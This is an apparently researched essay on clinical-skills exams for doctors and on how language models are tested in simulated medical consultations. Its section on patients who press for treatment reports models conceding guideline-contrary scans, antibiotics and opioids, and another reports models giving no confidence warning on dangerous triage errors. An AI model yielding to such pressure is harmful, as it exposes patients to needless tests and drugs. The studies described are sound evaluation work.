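A checklist breaks the encounter into actions that an examiner can tick, such as "asks whether the pain has moved". On a global rating scale, the examiner judges the whole performance, for instance from "clear fail" to "excellent". Checklists were part of the original attempt to make marking objective, but some examiners disliked them from the start, and one complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom".

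The more serious complaint is that a checklist, like the scoring of patient management problems, rewards asking everything. In the chest-pain station, a student who asks every question she has memorised might score 17 out of 20 and wrongly diagnose a heart attack, while an emergency doctor who quickly measures blood pressure in both arms and calls for a scan might score nine.

Brian Hodges and colleagues tested this in 1999 with 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 experienced family doctors, who each interviewed two simulated patients for 15 minutes. The experienced doctors scored significantly lower than the other two groups on the checklists and significantly higher on the global ratings. The study is small, and diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so it does not show that the doctors' higher ratings went with better diagnoses. Examiners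 can also see that a confident 50-year-old is probably not a student, and may give that person a higher global rating as a result. Still, the checklists are at least an incomplete measure of clinical skill, because students scored higher on them than experienced doctors.

Many exams use both scales, and one common way of setting the pass mark combines them. The examiner at each station ticks the checklist and separately gives a global grade, say from 0 for a fail and 1 for borderline up to 4. Exam staff then fit a straight line through the results of all the students. If the line is

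checklist score = 38 + 11 × grade

the pass mark is the score it predicts for a borderline student, 38 + 11 = 49%. The pass mark therefore rises and falls with the difficulty of the station. *Measuring the quality of an objective structured clinical examination* recommends checking R², the share of the variation in checklist scores that the grades account for. A low R² can mean that examiners are careless, but it can also mean that the checklist counts things that good clinicians don't do.

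The actors are another source of error. If one actor mentions his back pain as soon as a student says "tell me more", and the actor playing the same patient on another circuit waits for a direct question, the second actor's students take a harder exam.

### How many stations an exam needs

Reliability depends mostly on the number of stations because of case specificity. The Canadian exam had an average alpha of 0.77 for 20 cases, which implies an average correlation of about 0.14 between two cases. Applying the formula for alpha to this correlation gives the reliability of shorter and longer exams, here with ten minutes per station.

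| Stations | Testing time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 hour | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2 hours | 0.67 |
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.77 |
| 24 | 4 hours | 0.80 |
| 48 | 8 hours | 0.89 |

Published results are similar. Al Ghaithi (2016), in *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, found a mean alpha of 0.70 across 49 studies, and a mean cost of 353 dollars per candidate. Few exams reach 24 stations because of the cost, since each extra station needs another room, another actor and usually another examiner.

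Communication needs even more stations. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, concluded that communication is harder to measure reliably than clinical skills. A student may break bad news well but struggle to calm an angry parent. The Canadian exam scored communication in only three or four cases, with an alpha of 0.41. Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that a pass-or-fail decision would need 10 to 14 cases, which by the formula would give an alpha of about 0.67 to 0.74.

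### Unannounced patients, vignettes and charts

Examinees in an OSCE know they are being watched, and they may ask questions they would skip on a busy afternoon. John Peabody and colleagues avoided this problem in a study published in 2000 by sending actors unannounced to the clinics of 20 doctors, who had agreed to such visits but did not know which patients were actors. Each doctor saw eight cases, for a total of 160 visits. The researchers scored the care against the same criteria in three ways: from the actors' reports, the medical records of those visits, and the doctors' answers to written vignettes of the same cases.

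The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria according to the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records. Records probably understate care because doctors don't write down everything they do. The vignettes came closer to the actors' reports than the records did, which is good evidence that a written case can estimate the average quality of a group's care, but weaker evidence that it can assess individual doctors, since two methods can have similar averages and still rank people differently. The result does not extend to multiple-choice vignettes, because these were open-ended and the doctors had to write down what they would ask.

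### From exam scores to complaints

Tamblyn and colleagues asked whether the Canadian exam predicted how doctors later behaved. They followed 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. Over the next 2 to 12 years, provincial regulators upheld 696 patient complaints against them. The table shows how the rate of upheld complaints changed with each score, after adjustment for the doctor's sex, specialty, province and country of training.

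| Score | Reliability | Change in complaints for a score two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical-skills exam, overall | 0.77 | +19% |
| Communication | 0.41 | +38% |
| History and physical examination | 0.66 | −2% |
| Written problem-solving after the encounter | 0.54 | +2% |
| Written exam, multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | +25% |
| Written exam, key-feature problems | 0.64 | +51% |

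Communication scores predicted complaints even though their low reliability probably weakened the relationship. They also improved on the prediction from the key-feature problems alone. But the effect is too small to predict which individual doctors will receive complaints. The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores received 236 complaints, and the other three-quarters received 460.

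The score for history and physical examination, the part of the exam that no vignette can replace, did not predict complaints. Low reliability cannot be the main reason, because this score was more reliable than the one for communication. The checklists may have measured the wrong thing, and Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing checklist items the way exam committees choose key features. Complaints are also a poor way to detect bad history-taking, because patients can recognize rudeness but rarely know which questions a doctor failed to ask. Only 32 of the 696 upheld complaints were about inadequate assessment.

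*The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study*, a report by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues for the Medical Council of Canada, compared seven exam scores with 12 measures of practice, including prescribing and cancer screening. Communication scores were associated with six of the measures. For example, patients of doctors who scored two standard deviations higher in communication were 28% more likely to have a screening mammogram. The overall written exam score was also associated with six measures, and the history and examination score with one. About four of the 84 comparisons would look significant by chance.

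Some results linked higher exam scores to worse care. Male doctors with higher clinical-skills scores, for example, were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics cannot treat. Wenghofer and Boulet (2022), in *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice*, are therefore wrong to say that no study has found a negative relationship, though most of the evidence they review favours the exams.

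Other studies have found little evidence that clinical-skills exams predict later performance. In *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024), the written exam predicted complaints against 539 family doctors in Alberta, but the clinical-skills exam did not. Only 38 of the doctors had a complaint that the regulator had not dismissed, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Tsichlis and colleagues report that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States found that scores on its clinical-skills exam correlated modestly with later ratings of residents' communication and data interpretation, but not with ratings of their data gathering.

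### The end of the national exams

The US exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, began in 2004 and was unpopular with students throughout. By 2020 it cost American students $1,300, plus travel to one of six test centres. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, reports in *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam — Step 2 CS* that 95% of candidates from US and Canadian schools passed at the first attempt in 2019. Tsichlis and colleagues cite an estimate that finding one American student who failed more than once cost over $1.1 million.

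The exam stopped in March 2020 because it put candidates and actors in close contact during the pandemic. In May, the sponsors said they would bring back a better version within 12 to 18 months, but in January 2021 the US licensing exam programme announced that it had no plans to do so (USMLE, 2021). An online exam could not include a physical examination, and organisers also worried about unreliable connections and unequal access. One official said in a USMLE podcast that no single factor had led to the decision, and named the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the exam's value.

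The Medical Council of Canada tried harder to keep its exam going, moving it online in May 2021 after cancelling two sittings in 2020. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported that technical problems on one day kept at least half of the candidates from finishing. An actor said organisers had asked some actors to grade candidates with no clinical examiner present. The council ended the exam in June, by which time thousands of doctors were waiting for a qualification they needed for a full licence.

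Touchie and Pugh (2022), in *Cancel culture*, argue that Canada lost a safeguard. Even with pass rates of 90% to 97% among Canadian graduates, several hundred failed each year and had a reason to improve. They add that medical schools are reluctant to fail their own students and may teach clinical skills less if no national exam requires them. In one survey, 40% of directors of internal medicine placements said their schools had given these skills more emphasis or time after the US exam began. Both writers disclose that they had paid roles at the Medical Council of Canada.

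Smirnova (2022), in *Licensing exams in Canada*, takes the opposite view. The exam cost candidates 2,780 dollars in 2021 and provided 30% of the council's revenue, while the cheaper written exam predicted later practice better. She also cites a systematic review that found little evidence that national licensing exams make patients safer or doctors more competent. Her comparison is fair for the overall scores, but communication scores improved on the written exam's predictions, and a written exam cannot test how a doctor talks to a patient.

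Tsichlis and colleagues suspect that the US exam mainly tested spoken English. Foreign graduates now take an English test designed for health workers instead, and its pass rates are in the same range. But the same people would not necessarily fail both, and the argument hardly applies to graduates who grew up speaking English.

Medical schools still run clinical-skills exams, and some Florida schools have set up a shared one. South Korea kept its national test and redesigned it around patients in 2021. *A nationwide survey on the curriculum and educational resources* reports that nearly all the Korean schools that responded had since added practice encounters with patients to their clinical placements, as defenders of national exams would predict. But the teachers who ran those placements said the change in teaching had been small.

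## Language models in simulated consultations

By mid-2021 the United States and Canada had both dropped their national clinical-skills exams. Researchers have since given language models a simplified version of these exams. Because a model cannot physically examine a patient, the test is a conversation, usually typed. The model starts with little more than the patient's complaint and has to ask for the rest. The patient is either a human actor or a second language model whose instructions describe the case.

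Nearly all the studies grade the diagnosis, and some also grade how complete the history was. If the model can order tests, researchers may add up their cost. Actors and specialist physicians rate communication on scales borrowed from exams for human doctors. As in a human OSCE, the difficulty depends partly on how readily the patient volunteers information. A program playing the patient can also make mistakes that a trained actor would not.

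### AMIE and the patient actors

Google built AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, by training a language model on medical questions and transcripts of real and simulated consultations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, an actor had one typed consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists then judged the lists of diagnoses.

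AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the physicians, according to the table of trials in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

The communication ratings are weaker evidence than the diagnoses. The physicians used typed chat, which few of them use with patients, and AMIE wrote more words per consultation, which a reader may mistake for care. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not represent ordinary practice.

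To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, the researchers also gave it the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked for its own diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses it made from its own interviews, and more accurate than the physicians' in both cases. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it, and interpretation is the part of clinical reasoning that a written vignette can also test.

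The scenarios may have been too easy to reveal differences in information gathering. When the researchers cut the conversations short, the first ten turns were enough to produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses, whoever had asked the questions. Any competent interviewer will get most of the relevant information from a patient who has one coherent problem and answers directly.

Later trials extended the tasks. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors uploaded skin photographs, heart tracings and laboratory results during the chat. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* used 100 scenarios that spanned several visits.

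| Task | Physicians compared | Measure | Physicians | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text consultation | 20 | Diagnosis among the first three | 76% | 90% |
| Consultation with images and documents | 19 | Diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| Several visits | 21 | Plan appropriate at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

The last comparison may favour AMIE, because the researchers built the scenarios around published clinical guidance and designed this version of AMIE to look up such guidance as it reasoned.

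All three trials used primary care physicians for comparison. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) used physicians with less than five years' experience and a separate group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Everyone, including AMIE, worked under the same restrictions, and the exam included oversight. Outperforming these groups is not equivalent to outperforming experienced specialists.

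### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston who chatted by text with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in distress or the advice looked harmful. No physician had to, but in a sample of 100, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

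Eight weeks later the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its first three did in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. They judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

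The comparison is unfair to both sides. The clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have improved their work and influenced the final diagnosis in the record. But AMIE had only the typed conversation, while the clinicians met the patient.

The study was also limited to patients who had a single complaint that staff had already judged not to be an emergency, spoke mainly English and could use a computer. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. The 75% is still lower than the 90% from the trial with actors, even though the clinic used a newer model. The cases and the source of the correct answer also differed between the two studies, so the use of real patients may not explain the gap.

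### The same cases as vignettes and as conversations

CRAFT-MD, which Shreya Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, measures how much harder it is for models to diagnose a case through conversation than from a written vignette. Tu and colleagues could not measure this because they did not give AMIE its cases as vignettes. Johri and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models on 2,000 cases, mostly in the style of US board exams. One program played the patient, and another marked the diagnosis.

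GPT-4 diagnosed 82% of cases correctly when given the full vignette and a list of options, 49% when given the vignette without options, and 26% when it had to interview the patient and diagnose without options. Removing the options lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points, and replacing the vignette with a conversation lowered it by another 23.

Incomplete interviews explain only part of the second drop. GPT-4 collected the full relevant history in 71% of its conversations. If it had diagnosed 49% of those patients, as it did from vignettes, and none of the others, it would have scored about 35%. Assuming that the patients it interviewed fully were about as hard to diagnose as the rest, the remaining nine points of the drop suggest that GPT-4 also had trouble using findings that came out piecemeal over a conversation.

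AMIE and GPT-4 therefore seem to have lost accuracy at different points. But AMIE was specially trained for consultations, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. CRAFT-MD also had no comparison group of doctors, who would probably do worse in conversation than on written cases too.

### Ordering tests through a gatekeeper

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, developed at Microsoft. In most simulated consultations the examinee can only ask questions, but in this benchmark the examinee can also order any test and must pay for it. The benchmark consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences of information, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood.

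At each step, the examinee asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole published case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request, such as a named blood test rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results or give hints. When the examinee commits, a second model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same. A separate program adds up the bill, charging $300 for each visit and a US hospital's prices for the tests.

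Microsoft tested its own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of three diagnoses with probabilities, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the work for consistency.

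| Examinee | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel made o3 only slightly more accurate but greatly reduced the cost of diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons early, asked whether the patient had drunk hand sanitizer, and confirmed it with blood tests for $795. A vignette would have hidden this difference by giving both the same findings.

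The physicians' score of 20% needs careful interpretation. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the journal chooses cases for being hard and instructive. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and took only the 56 most recent, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference did not favour the models, which tended to do better on the recent cases.

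The researchers also barred the physicians from search engines, language models and other online sources, because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that textbooks, colleagues and other resources are part of how doctors work. Such a ban hardly affects a model, which has already been trained on much of the literature.

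*Science* published the study in October 2026 with a different comparison from the preprint's. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% and generalists who could consult reference materials scored 36%. If the cases and physicians were comparable to those in the preprint, the preprint's ban on outside sources had lowered the physicians' scores considerably. MAI-DxO still solved more than twice as many cases as the generalists. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions. This result is useful support because such patients are closer to ordinary practice than the puzzle-like journal cases.

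None of the 304 journal cases describes a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. A system that suspected a rare disease in every patient would lose nothing on these cases except the price of the tests, so the 85.5% result shows little about false alarms. Tu and colleagues included ten scenarios without a new disease in the AMIE trial, too few to show a significant difference.

### When members of the public do the asking

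A simulated patient can behave consistently across examinees and still not behave like a real person. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

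When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% in the control group. The model users chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They left out important details and often did not adopt correct suggestions from the models.

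Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models given the same scenarios and task. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, so an evaluation that relied on them would have missed most of the problem.

The participants were also acting out an illness they didn't have. Someone in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a written description, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the comparison between people and simulated users doesn't depend on how good the models were, because both groups used the same ones.

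### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. They gave the model a vignette in a single message instead of simulating a patient, and told it not to ask clarifying questions. It had to answer with a letter, from A (stay at home) through C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now).

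In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 51.6% error rate to 33 wrong answers out of 64. The 64 answers came from only four vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Two vignettes described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

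An earlier version of the paper attributed the models' errors to the exam-like format rather than to their ability. Its main evidence was an asthma case written by the researchers, in which the correct answer was emergency care. Three of the five models chose it in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

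The researchers then tested six models on the original vignettes in four formats, and the effect reversed. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
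| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 20.8% |

Forcing a choice caused failures in the earlier experiment but removed them in this one. The current version of the paper therefore withdraws the broader claim, and its title now includes the phrase "not only model capability".

The 50% looks like a replication of the original figure, but the errors were mild. In every one, the model advised getting medical care the same day, which the marking scheme put under C. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the models typically said to check blood sugar and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. When asked for a letter, all six models chose D for the same message in every run. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers to these vignettes thought C was appropriate and safe.

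The evidence doesn't support either side's strongest claim. Four vignettes about two diseases are too few to establish a failure rate for emergencies in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six general-purpose models, not ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that the product is safe. On the asthma vignette without test results, most models failed to choose D in any format. The reviewing clinician doubted that D was the only defensible answer, so part of the dispute is about whether the answer key is right.

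About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient could check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test consisted of one message, so the model got no reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want later tests to let the model ask questions, with the patient's answers scripted in advance so that no program has to improvise them.

*ELICITED* (2026) builds interactive triage conversations from health records. It also checks models' calibration when they make the most dangerous errors, giving one of the two least urgent levels to a patient whose record shows one of the two most urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors. Some other models did not, so a nurse who relied on their stated confidence would have had no warning.

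### Patients who press for treatment

A model that knows the guidelines may still give in when a patient argues. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated emergency consultations. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who wanted a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for a strained back, all of which guidelines advise against. The model playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions.

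The patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour or citing a supposed journal article, and kept asking for ten exchanges whatever the doctor said. Peng and colleagues ran each combination five times with each of 19 models, totalling 1,425 consultations.

The models gave in about 36% of the time overall, but individual rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for scans. Overall, the models agreed most often to scans (44.0%) and least often to opioids (27.2%). Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from opioids is more vivid in the models' training text. Newer and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

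The choice among the five tactics made almost no difference, with success rates between 35.1% and 39.3%. This may be because, as the researchers think, the models that give in do so under any pressure. But one program wrote all the patients' lines and was instructed to return to the same request after every refusal, so the tactics may have been more alike than if five different people had used them.

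The patient's persistence also affects the rate. If a doctor gives in with a probability of 4.4% at each exchange, independently of the others, the chance of giving in at least once over ten exchanges is 1 − 0.956¹⁰, or about 36%. If the patient stops after three refusals, it is about 13%. Real patients often accept a good explanation, but the simulated patient could not, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the rates. The study did not include human doctors, who also prescribe unnecessary antibiotics under pressure, so we can't tell from it whether 36% is worse than their rate.

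### Where a program makes a poor patient

Simulated patients played by a program may volunteer too much. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated consultations used to train AMIE. The program playing the patient received the whole vignette and was told to "respond to the doctor's questions honestly", with no rule about what to hold back. A human actor's script, like the one for the man with the torn aorta, has such rules. Without them, a program can answer "Anything else?" by reciting the rest of the vignette, and the consultation then no longer tests information gathering.

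The gatekeeper prevents this by refusing vague requests, but it is artificial in another way because it answers in clinical language. A patient might say only that her chest "feels funny" and leave the doctor to work out what she means. In a simulation of its consultations, AMIE coped with many kinds of patient personality but diagnosed less accurately when the program played a patient with poor English, which suggests that the way patients express themselves matters.

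The records used to script a simulated patient can also make the case too tidy. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ferber and colleagues simulated an emergency department from hospital records. On 311 cases, their AI system diagnosed 87.8% correctly and ten physicians diagnosed 78.1%. The system also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. But the program playing the patient drew its answers from discharge summaries, which doctors write after reaching a diagnosis and which leave out much of what turned out to be irrelevant.

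Programs that play patients can be consistent. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a simulated patient with possible meningitis mentioned a stiff neck in 19 of 20 runs of the same case. Examiners train human actors for weeks to get similar agreement. This consistency makes the exam fairer to examinees, but it does not make the patient realistic, because a frightened person with meningitis might not mention her neck at all.

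Another problem arises when the examinee asks about something the case does not cover. In early trials the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which gave the examinee a clue that the doctors in the published case had not checked it. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including both real and invented results, and found problems with only eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

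That review checked for leaks, but an invented result can mislead an examinee without leaking anything. Suppose the patient has a clot in the lung and the case doesn't mention her legs. If a program answers that her calves are normal, it invents evidence against the correct diagnosis, and an examinee who reasons well will judge a clot less likely.

The opposite error is also possible, because the gatekeeper has the final diagnosis in its file. A real test might detect a disease in 70% of the patients who have it and falsely detect it in 10% of those who do not, a likelihood ratio of 7. If the gatekeeper always invents a positive result for the true disease and a normal one for every other disease, the simulated test is never wrong. Examinees who order many tests that are not in the published case would gain the most. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

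Models also do most of the marking. For the *New England Journal* cases, the judge was o3, which was also the model inside MAI-DxO. Physicians independently marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five. In four of these, o3 had been too strict, so the check found no evidence that o3 favoured its own answers.

Three language models voted on how the doctor handled each consultation with an insistent patient, and two clinicians independently marked 95 of the consultations. The clinicians and the models agreed almost perfectly on whether the doctor had given in. But the models' vote found no consultations in which the doctor avoided the request without giving clear guidance, while one clinician found 5 and the other found 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash had flagged seven, and the other two models outvoted it. The models' vote classed 55.8% of the consultations as good refusals, compared with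 49.5% and 44.2% for the clinicians. The automatic marking can therefore record good care when a patient leaves with neither the scan nor a reason for not having it.

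## Whether validity evidence from people carries over to models

When researchers give a clinical reasoning exam to a language model, they usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. Scores on the exam measure clinical reasoning in people.
2. A model takes the same exam.
3. The model's score therefore measures its clinical reasoning.

Validity evidence from people carries over to models only if whatever produces a high score in people also produces it in a model. A student has few ways to score well without reasoning, but a model can memorise far more. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that examiners refined licensing exams over decades by observing people, and that there is no compelling reason to assume the exams work the same way for models.

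One can fairly judge a model by whether its answers are right, regardless of how it reached them, but this replaces a claim about reasoning with a prediction that the model will also be right about patients. Supporting that prediction takes evidence from models. How much of the human evidence still applies varies across the five sources of validity evidence.

### Cases the model may have seen

Evidence about content carries over best. If clinicians agree that a set of chest pain cases covers the common and the dangerous causes, that remains true when a model takes the exam. But examiners care about coverage because they expect someone who handles these cases to handle similar ones. Contamination, the presence of exam cases in a model's training data, undermines that inference. A model that has memorised a fifth of the questions and can answer 70% of the others will score 76%, which overstates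 how well it would do on new cases.

McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that published case reports may be in the training data and that public benchmarks can enter it after release. They also describe how a case can reveal its own answer. For example, if the record of a patient with suspected sepsis mentions antibiotics, the model can infer what the doctors concluded.

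One check for contamination is to compare cases published before and after the model's training data ends. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of their *Science* study, reports that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the older *New England Journal* cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, which fits counts of 87 of 109 and 25 of 34. The difference isn't significant, but with so few newer cases, the model's true advantage on the older cases could be as large as 23 points. Unpublished cases, like the study's six private vignettes and most of McCoy's script concordance questions, are a better safeguard against contamination.

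### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Examiners study the response process by asking students to explain their answers, as Wan and colleagues did for script concordance tests. A model will also explain its answers on request. But *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cautions that a plausible explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. It cites work in which models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would alter their own output. People also invent reasons after the fact, so explanations are imperfect evidence for students too.

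Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes is more informative. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) did this with intensive-care records. With the previous assessment held fixed, the models reacted more strongly to worsening breathing than to a matching improvement. A hospital may want to act sooner on bad news, but that preference should affect the decision to treat, not the estimate of risk.

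Zeng and Zhang also raised the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% while holding the current evidence fixed, which moved the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. Whether that is too much depends on what the earlier estimate adds. If it rests only on information already in the current record, the new estimate shouldn't move. If it rests on separate evidence and the current findings are neutral, Bayes' rule would move the new estimate by the full 80 points. The more worrying result is that when models changed their estimates after seeing an earlier judgement, their error increased more often than it decreased, and prompting did not fix this.

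*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) follows 181 cases through six successive diagnoses. A new fact arrived 330 times while the working diagnosis was wrong, and the next diagnosis was also wrong 272 of those times (82%). Some of those facts may not have been enough to reveal the right answer, so this figure may overstate how often reasoning failed. Still, a vignette that presents every finding at once would not show errors persisting in this way.

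### Wordings, runs and the spread between models

A model's reliability also depends on the wording of the prompt. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 322 radiology quiz cases with three versions of the prompt. It diagnosed 64.9% correctly with no context and 70.2% when the prompt described them as quiz cases. When the prompt described them as primary care cases, accuracy was significantly lower than with no context.

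When a model changes its answer because a case is introduced as a journal's quiz rather than a visit to a family doctor, part of the change is sound reasoning, not instability. Rare diseases are more common in the quiz than in the clinic, so the introduction changes the starting probabilities. Human examinees always know that they are taking an exam, so a prompt that leaves this out gives the model a slightly different test.

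Other wording changes matter less. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports that telling the model it was a medical expert, or changing the confidence scale, had little effect on accuracy. Adding three worked examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 60.1% to 63.5%. Du and colleagues found that, without suitable prompting, models rewrote about two in five expressions of uncertainty as definite statements. Telling the models to preserve the uncertainty reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. This bias towards certainty is better evidence of overconfidence than their results on neighbouring levels.

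A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. This variation is easier to study in models than in people, because a model can start afresh on every run while a student remembers the questions. McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs and a fixed version of the model, since a developer may update it after the study. But more runs do not address case specificity, because a hundred runs of five cases still cover only five cases.

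Reliability figures from a class of students cannot be reused for models either. In the earlier example, a measurement error of 5 points gave a reliability of 0.8 among students whose abilities varied widely. If the abilities of the leading models have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same error gives a reliability of 4 / (4 + 25), or about 0.14, and the differences in their scores mostly reflect measurement error.

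### No counterpart to experience

Scores on clinical reasoning exams usually rise with a doctor's experience, which is some evidence that the exams measure reasoning. Models have no clinical experience, so this check can't be applied to them directly. Size or release date could stand in for experience, but larger and newer models usually recall more facts too, as senior doctors do, so their higher scores may not reflect better reasoning. Checking whether models with higher exam scores also perform better on real patients is more useful.

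Alaa and colleagues tried this with MedQA by matching each question to ten hospital notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They then measured how often each model was right about those patients, both overall and when it had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that every question's matched patients count equally.

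| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, MedQA question right | Real cases, MedQA question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

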